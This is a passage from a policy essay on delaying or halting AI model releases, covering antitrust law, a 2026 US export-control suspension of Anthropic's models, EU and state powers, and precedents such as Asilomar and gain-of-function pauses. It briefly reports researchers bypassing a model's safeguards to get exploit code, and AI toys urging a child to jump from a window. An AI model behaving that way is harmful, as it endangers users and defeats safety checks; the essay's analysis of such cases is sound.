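A false alarm does more harm when it stops several companies at once. Suppose five developers each use the test from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models. Even if all five models are harmless, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will be flagged and stop everyone. Requiring a second, independent positive result would cut that chance to about 5 percent, but the two tests together would catch only 81 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent. It would make sense for the first company to pause after one positive result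 and for the others to join only after the second.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they hire the same auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

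Without an agreement or a law, nobody can enforce any of this. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes that would let employees report that their company had skipped a test. A company could also let an auditor or industry body read its documents, interview its staff and attend its meetings.

In a survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This strongly supports the second step, but the statement didn't cover stopping other companies.

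### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

American competition law is a serious obstacle to developers agreeing on a delay. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they treat some kinds as per se illegal, which means they don't consider any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, because scarcity lets companies raise prices. Felstead (2026) warns in the Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

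Suppose the invented developer and two rivals have flaw-finding models and agree to wait three months before releasing them. During that time, customers can't buy such a model from any of the three, and all three can keep selling their older products without new competition. The companies may be acting only out of concern for safety, but a cartel could make the same agreement.

Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. An American engineering association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that this competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt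 people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow a lenient federal policy.

Felstead finds that the risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, if each developer decides alone | Rivals may carry on |
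| Agreement between developers | A promise to competitors | High | A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement | One company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Legal duty | A statute | Largely disappears | Congress has to pass it |

To make a joint pause effective, companies need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, inspections, and penalties for cheating, but these measures are also good evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause riskier under antitrust law. It is safer for a developer to publish its test results and announce its own hold, without asking rivals for promises or offering any. Rivals can then decide for themselves. This may work when the evidence is alarming and the hold is short, but each company has to accept that the others may not follow.

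Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Such guidance would help, though it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A statute would solve more of the problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals, but Felstead doesn't expect one soon. He also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

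### The US government and Claude Fable 5

A government can order several companies to stop without needing them to reach an agreement. It may also have intelligence about attackers that no company has. But it can use its power to punish a critic or help a favoured company. In June 2026, the United States had no law written for imposing AI delays.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with his refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order told agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026).

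A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cited a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

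On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

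#### The legal basis

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

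Both grounds were open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown, the department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. Nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for foreigners in every country.

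The legal tool was also a poor match for the danger. If Fable 5's safeguards were faulty, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not restrict American users. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else.

#### The reasons and the evidence

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. But it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

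The most detailed public account of the evidence is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

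If Anthropic's tests were sound, the technique added almost no risk. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter.

There was a better argument for a short suspension. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. If researchers had found a narrow way around the safeguards within three days, somebody might soon find a much broader one. A government worried about this could reasonably have asked for two weeks to examine the safeguards, since Anthropic could restore a hosted model at any time. But the order applied "until further notice" and, as far as the public could tell, wasn't based on that argument.

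In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks by CAISI, the government's testers (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because a model can have very strong safeguards and still be too dangerous if they fail. Without CAISI's report, outsiders can't tell whether the government reasoned that way.

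#### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he credited two weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although an executive order had disclaimed any need for approval.

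Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again but gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

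The suspension led to a repair that Anthropic thought unnecessary for preventing serious attacks. Without a public comparison of the old and new safeguards, there is little evidence that suspending the model for 18 days made anyone safer.

By mid-July, the government had not published its technical assessment, its standard for restricting a model, its reasons for treating Anthropic differently from other companies, or the detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments. Reporters had obtained the letter of 12 June, which the department did not release when it acted.

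#### Objections

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had asked for most of this information in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions included whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first, who would decide to restore access, and on what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process for controlling an emerging technology. Kessler told the committee in July that no interagency review was required, but he was comparing the department's letter with an ordinary licence application, which is a different procedure from the one the members asked about.

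Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist earlier in the year. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the department could end the speculation by publishing the threat it was addressing and the steps that would resolve it. There is no public proof that politics drove the decision, but the suspicion is hard to dispel while the evidence of a threat stays secret, even if that evidence is good.

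The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The US government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. It was the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch.

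OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government cited security concerns. TechSpot said The Information had reported that officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. The criteria for approving a company were unclear.

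OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026) but said it was not how it preferred to release models. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so refusing might have been risky. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

OpenAI set the general launch for 9 July after technical tests and further talks, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). Reports described this as clearance from the White House, but an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that the administration had approved the launch, saying OpenAI didn't need approval.

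| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Order backed by penalties | Request |
| Legal basis given | Export control law | None |
| Start | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at launch |
| Who had access | Nobody at first, then selected US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Stated reason | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Cybersecurity |
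| Technical assessment published by the government | None | None |
| End | Controls withdrawn on 30 June | General launch set for 9 July |

The request was the better way to delay a release. It came before the public had the model, so it didn't interrupt anyone's work, and approved companies could use the model in the meantime. OpenAI also expected a broad launch within weeks, while Anthropic's customers didn't know how long their suspension would last. But an order has a legal basis that somebody can challenge in court, whereas a request leaves very little to challenge, even when the company feels it has no choice.

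### Powers already in law

The European Union has a more explicit power to stop a release. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026.

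The Commission can demand documents from the company and, if those aren't enough, test the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by warning of a systemic risk. Systemic risks come from the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it.

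Article 93 doesn't repeat this condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. But EU measures have to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a new safeguard. The Commission can also open a dialogue with the company and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. The developer of the flaw-finding model might, for example, commit to keeping flaw-finding switched off in Europe for three months. The Commission's power covers models supplied to the European market, so it is poorly suited to delaying a training run or research use inside an American company.

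California's SB 53 doesn't let the state block a release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before deploying it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A written promise to hold back a dangerous model therefore has some legal force in California. But a company can remove that promise from its framework before releasing the model, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

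The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires disclosure and incident reports, much like California's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both states' laws as transparency legislation.

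The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides even weaker authority to delay a release. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These may help a company recognize when to hold back a model. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so neither the auditor nor the president gains legal power to stop a release.

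### Proposals for a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June that the government be able to block or reverse a model's release if it posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. He compares AI models with aircraft, which have to meet a regulator's safety standards before they can carry passengers. Developers of models above a certain level of computing power would have to submit them to outside testing in these areas. A government agency could run the tests, or license and inspect private testers.

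Anthropic said on 12 June that it supported a power to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order it had just received met none of those standards. A company can consistently support a law and object to an order that doesn't follow one, but Anthropic hasn't yet had to show that it would accept a well-reasoned decision against one of its own models.

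In November, Amodei extended the proposal to earlier stages. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a rule under which companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Authorities could halt training, internal use or release if a model posed unacceptable risks, or if it reached a certain capability level without matching safeguards. The outline also includes embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day waiting period. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

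Under the June proposal, a regulator could stop the public release of the flaw-finding model while the company's staff went on using it to build a stronger one. The November version would let the regulator stop that internal use as well.

Some critics think the companies would end up controlling the regulator. The entrepreneur Le Pogam expects the established laboratories to write the rules. A high enough threshold would spare most small companies, including ones that build products on other companies' models, but not a newcomer trying to train a frontier model. The largest companies also employ many of the people who know how to test such models. Independent testers paid from a common fund would reduce the regulator's dependence on those companies, since a company couldn't choose an auditor it expected to be lenient.

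Le Pogam also fears the opposite problem, a regulator that answers to nobody. Freedom Bunker summarised his argument as a complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. The Fable 5 order is good evidence that this danger is real. Amodei's June proposal does call for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions but doesn't explain how that would work.

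Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams reported that some safety experts believe it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi rejects Amodei's premise that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Kessler made the opposite objection, telling the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

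The twelve questions from the House members would be a good starting point for a law. The law could require the agency to publish its criteria, apply the same tests to comparable models, give the developer a chance to fix the fault, and name the official who decides. Mayer Brown suggests that even under existing export law, the department could publish technical parameters for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know when a restriction might apply.

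Any right of appeal would also have to work quickly, because a court that takes six months to hear a case can't correct a mistaken three-month hold. Legion LegalTech sued 11 days after the Fable 5 order, and the controls ended a week later. A judge could review the evidence within days, in private if making it public would help attackers, and the order could lapse after a few weeks unless the agency justified it again.

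## What earlier moratoria and regulatory holds required

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to justify a hold on a drug trial in writing soon after imposing it. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the FDA and may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* defines this as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that has begun. During a hold on a proposed trial, doctors may not give anyone the drug. If the trial has begun, they can't enrol new patients, and they should take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA lets those patients continue for their own safety.

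The regulation lets FDA put a hold on a first trial in humans if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, if their briefing document is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. FDA can also stop a later trial if its design clearly can't meet its aims. Missing information is the most useful ground for AI because it lets the agency act without proving that a drug is dangerous, though the agency still has to explain what is missing.

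Before ordering a clinical hold, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the company unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, according to its *Procedures for clinical hold*. The FDA says that discussion resolves most potential holds. If discussion fails, an official can order the hold by telephone, and a written explanation must follow within 30 days. Once the company has answered every objection, the agency has 30 days to reply. If a hold stays unresolved for more than a year, the whole application can become inactive, according to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024).

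This timetable would be too slow for the hypothetical flaw-finding model. If a regulator took the full 30 days to explain a three-month hold and another 30 to answer the developer, only a month would be left for repairs. For an AI hold of that length, the regulator would need to give written reasons within days. The commerce secretary's letter on Claude Fable 5 took effect within hours, but no public explanation of the technical evidence followed.

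### Acting before the evidence is complete

International trade law has a rule for cases where nobody can assess the risk properly yet. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally have to base food safety and animal and plant health measures on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 of the agreement on such measures makes an exception, which UNCTAD's *Dispute Settlement*, a United Nations training course, divides into four conditions:

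- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The country bases its measure on the pertinent information it does have.
- It seeks the additional information it needs.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1999 that a country must meet all four conditions. Japan had required exporters to test their pest treatments separately on each variety of a fruit, such as apples. It lost because, after nearly four years under the agreement, it still hadn't collected the information that would show whether separate tests were necessary, although this would have been fairly easy. In a later case, the Appellate Body explained that evidence is insufficient when it doesn't permit an adequate risk assessment, not merely when some scientific doubt remains.

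Applied to AI, this would stop a regulator from holding a model for a year because of uncertainty that two weeks of tests could resolve. It would also require whoever imposed the hold to look for evidence.

"A reasonable period of time" is still a loose limit. In 2003 the EU made its ban on meat from cattle treated with any of five growth hormones provisional while it sought more complete evidence. The WTO Appellate Body later overturned a finding that the evidence was already sufficient, but could not itself decide whether it was. The ban was still in force more than twenty years after the EU made it provisional.

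Under the European Commission's 2000 *Communication on the precautionary principle*, measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, and be consistent with measures already taken elsewhere. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, review the measure as science advances, and be able to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. People who reject precaution as a general principle can still use these tests. If switching off a model's flaw-finding capability would give nearly the same protection as holding the whole model, the full hold is disproportionate. If a regulator holds one company's model while an equally capable rival stays on sale, it has to explain the difference.

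### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the work.

That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The group asked for caution with other animal DNA but did not seek to restrict most of molecular biology. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules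 from spreading.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, but they ruled out the most dangerous experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause for its full seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear. The experiments may have been safe all along, so this history is better evidence that scientists can keep to a pause than that the pause prevented a disaster.

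The rules that followed probably hindered research more than the pause itself did. Stephen Hall describes one result in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), his history of the race to make human insulin in bacteria. American rules required the strictest containment for work with the natural human gene, so a Harvard team took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, in 1978. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Meanwhile, scientists working with Genentech, a new company, had built the gene chemically. The strict requirement didn't apply to synthetic DNA, even though both teams wanted bacteria that made the same human protein. The scientists working with Genentech could therefore use an ordinary laboratory, and they succeeded first.

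### The gain-of-function funding pause

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Scientists in the Netherlands and the United States had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and accidents at government laboratories had raised doubts about containment. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more likely to spread between them through the air. The government also asked scientists already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily.

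The pause exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. An agency head could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the New York Times in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had let 10 of them resume. Five of the 10 concerned MERS, for which researchers needed infected animals to test vaccines and drugs. Since nearly half of the projects were exempted, either the original definition was too broad or the exemptions were too generous, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

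The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. An advisory board held hearings, the National Academies organised meetings, and a contractor wrote a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages. The health department adopted its policy in December 2017, 38 months after the pause began. From then on, a panel reviewed the riskiest proposals individually. It cleared two bird flu projects in 2018, and the public learned of the decisions only when Science reported them the following February.

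The pause applied only to American federal money, so laboratories with private or foreign funding could carry on. Nobody has good figures for how much research moved to them. NIH also had to judge which of its own projects the definition covered. In 2016 it decided that the pause did not cover planned bat coronavirus experiments that it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American organisation. It told the organisation to stop and report back if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. A rule based on what researchers can "reasonably expect" requires predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done. AI developers face the same difficulty when they decide whether to train a model that might reach a capability threshold.

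After the 2017 policy, another suspension came in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place.

### Limits on facial recognition

The closest precedents in software come from facial recognition. On 10 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police from using its Rekognition service to identify faces. It exempted organisations that use the software to find missing and exploited children. The moratorium was meant to last one year, and Amazon hoped Congress would pass rules in that time. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

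Amazon's decision did little to keep the technology from police, because other companies already sold it and continued to do so. One of them, Clearview AI, had built its database from photographs on websites and social media. Amazon could still reasonably refuse to support a use it thought lacked proper rules.

City bans reached further because they applied to every supplier. San Francisco adopted the first in a major American city in May 2019. Within months it had to amend the law because it would have covered the ordinary smartphones that city staff unlocked with their faces. Police also got round such bans through other agencies. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring force since their city's ban. San Francisco's police had asked other agencies for at least five searches, though none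 produced a match. These numbers are small, so the bans probably stopped most searches, but the Post could count only the requests it found in records.

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022 because city leaders were worried about rising crime. The new rules allowed only searches for particular suspects, but in 2025 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had spent about two years receiving automatic alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned faces in the street. Replacing the ban with rules that allowed some uses had made it harder to see what officers were doing, because some use of the technology was now normal.

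### AI chatbots in children's toys

Two American states have now passed moratoria on one kind of AI product. California's governor signed the first on 10 September 2026. The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making or selling toys for children under 16 that contain a companion chatbot, meaning one that can keep up a relationship with its user and meet social needs. The definition excludes customer service bots, some video game characters, and voice assistants that don't form a lasting relationship. The ban expires on 1 January 2031.

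New York's governor signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* reported that the ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under and starts on 22 February 2027, so shops could still sell them for Christmas. It doesn't apply to dolls that play recorded phrases. WXXI News' *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026) reported that Pennsylvania was also considering a moratorium. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported that a bill to regulate the toys in Maryland died.

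Supporters have good evidence that some of these toys behave badly. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a tester who told a robot called Miko about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. An analysis for the California State Assembly cited toys that gave children sexual advice and told them how to find knives. It also cited a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot that wasn't in a toy. These examples show that serious failures happen, but not how often they happen or how the toys affect children over several years.

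It is unclear who will study AI toys while the bans are in force. California's sponsor wanted four years so that lawmakers could modernise the rules, according to California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, but the law doesn't order a study. New York's original bill did. The March version, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), required four state officials to publish a report within four years on 15 topics, including emotional dependence, privacy and whether parents used the controls. Legislators would then have had a year to act on the report before the ban expired. The amended bill that the New York State Senate passed in June has no such section, although its sponsor's press release still described the study.

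The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoria and says it would rather study the toys' safety. It has a commercial interest, but its objection is partly right, because a ban that orders no research removes the product without answering the questions that led to the ban. Researchers can still test toys from other states, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested five before the New York signing. Studies that follow children for longer would need funding. Even then, tests of toys in 2027 may be of little use to legislators judging the models inside toys in 2031.

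### The EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026), a specialist in AI law, quotes the relevant clause and explains that the ban always covers systems built for this purpose. It covers a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them. So although the ban has no end date, the developer of a general image generator can get its product out of the ban by adding those safeguards.

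This rule is well designed for a company that wants to comply, because it targets one function, leaves the rest of the model available, and specifies what the developer has to achieve. It doesn't yet specify how much protection is adequate. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the European Commission had published draft guidelines and would take comments until 8 January 2027.

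Many of the companies behind these images don't want to comply. On the first day of the EU's ban, nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" sites were still online. Mantzarlis (2026) confirmed in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest ones were accessible in at least two EU countries. According to an audit described in a press release from Austria's Green party (Grüne, 2026), the ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to each site. None refused it, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and five delivered a nude image for free.

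An audit on the first day can't show that the ban has failed, but it gives later audits a baseline. Some EU countries also weren't ready to enforce the ban. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed national regulators, which were due 15 months earlier, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which retells a Politico report.

Fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover may not deter an anonymous operator outside Europe. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in sexual deepfakes or on sites associated with them, and that most of the harm came from small, often offshore sites. They want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility, and the ban to cover people who misuse open-weight models. The audit suggests that pressure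 on suppliers could work, because all ten sites used Cloudflare's web services, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through established companies such as Visa or PayPal. That pressure would not affect someone running an open model at home, who needs none of these services.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It defined superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

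The statement names a capability but no particular model, training run or product. It would not restrict less powerful AI, though a regulator would have to decide which systems were likely to lead to superintelligence. It is an appeal and has no legal force. In the United States, the bill by Casar and Sanders would turn a similar idea into law, while Trump has promised never to stifle AI.

Public support is the easier condition to measure, since a government could hold a referendum or commission regular surveys. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64 percent of American adults thought superintelligence should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe. But support can change quickly after an accident or a medical breakthrough, and the statement doesn't specify which country's public would count.

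Scientific consensus is harder to establish because someone has to decide who counts as a scientist, how much disagreement is acceptable, and what evidence could persuade the doubters about a system that nobody may build. Developers could study weaker models, but critics could always reply that a superintelligent one might behave differently. Supporters of the prohibition may accept this because they think the burden of proof should be very high before an irreversible step. In that case, they should defend the proposal as a permanent ban, since it could become one.

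### How end conditions fail

Temporary stops often last longer than expected. The table adds three cases. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA work at Harvard while a citizens' board studied it. In 2012 flu researchers paused their transmission experiments to explain them to the public. In 1999 EU countries stopped approving genetically modified crops.

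| What stopped | What was to end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, 1974 | Better evidence or containment | 7 months |
| Higher-risk DNA work in Cambridge, 1976 | 3 months | 7 months |
| Bird flu transmission experiments, 2012 | 60 days | 12 months |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | New government policy | 38 months |
| EU approval of modified crops, 1999 | New regulatory regime | About 5 years |
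| Police use of Amazon's face matching, 2020 | 1 year | Extended indefinitely after 11 months |
| EU imports of hormone-treated meat, provisional since 2003 | More complete evidence | More than 20 years |

All three stops with a fixed length overran it. People remember controversial cases better than holds that ended quietly on time, so the list probably exaggerates how often holds overrun. Even so, the invented developer should work out what happens if three months become seven, as they did in Cambridge. At $200 million a month, the hold would cost $1.4 billion, while the chance of a head start for defenders would rise only from 63 to 71 percent. The break-even probability of danger would rise from 3.8 to about 7.9 percent, so a developer that put the probability at 5 percent would accept the planned three-month hold but not a seven-month one.

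A ban's end date is easy to check, and nobody has to agree about the evidence for the ban to end. But the date can arrive before anyone has done the work needed to answer the questions behind the ban, which is the main risk with the toy bans. Legislators then have to choose between letting the product back with those questions unanswered and extending the ban for the same reason they passed it.

An evidence condition ties the delay to its reason. It works only if someone has the money and the duty to collect the evidence, and both sides know what result would end the delay. Otherwise, the side that prefers the status quo has little reason to look for evidence. The EU, for example, had less reason to finish its research on hormones while the import ban stayed in place. A condition can also be impossible to meet if it demands proof that a general-purpose product will never cause harm.

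Waiting for a new institution makes sense when the problem is a lack of rules, but it fails if the people waiting can't make anyone write them. Amazon depended on Congress to write them. The EU's member states had more control over their own rules, and *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* describes their plan to stop approvals until they agreed on a more rigorous system. They agreed on one, and approvals resumed in 2004. A WTO panel later ruled that the stop had caused undue delay.

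Consensus worked at Asilomar because a fairly small group of specialists could meet in one place, and most of them wanted to get back to work. Even there, some prominent scientists disagreed with the final statement, and the organisers went ahead with the support of a large majority. A consensus condition for AI would need a similar way to proceed despite disagreement, because if everyone had to agree, a single opponent could keep the stop in place for ever.

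Every end condition also needs a default in case nobody acts. California's toy ban will expire unless legislators extend it, while Amazon's restriction will continue until Amazon lifts it. The better default depends on which mistake is easier to correct. A hold on a hosted model can safely expire by default because the developer can reimpose it, but a hold on publishing weights should continue until someone decides to end it.

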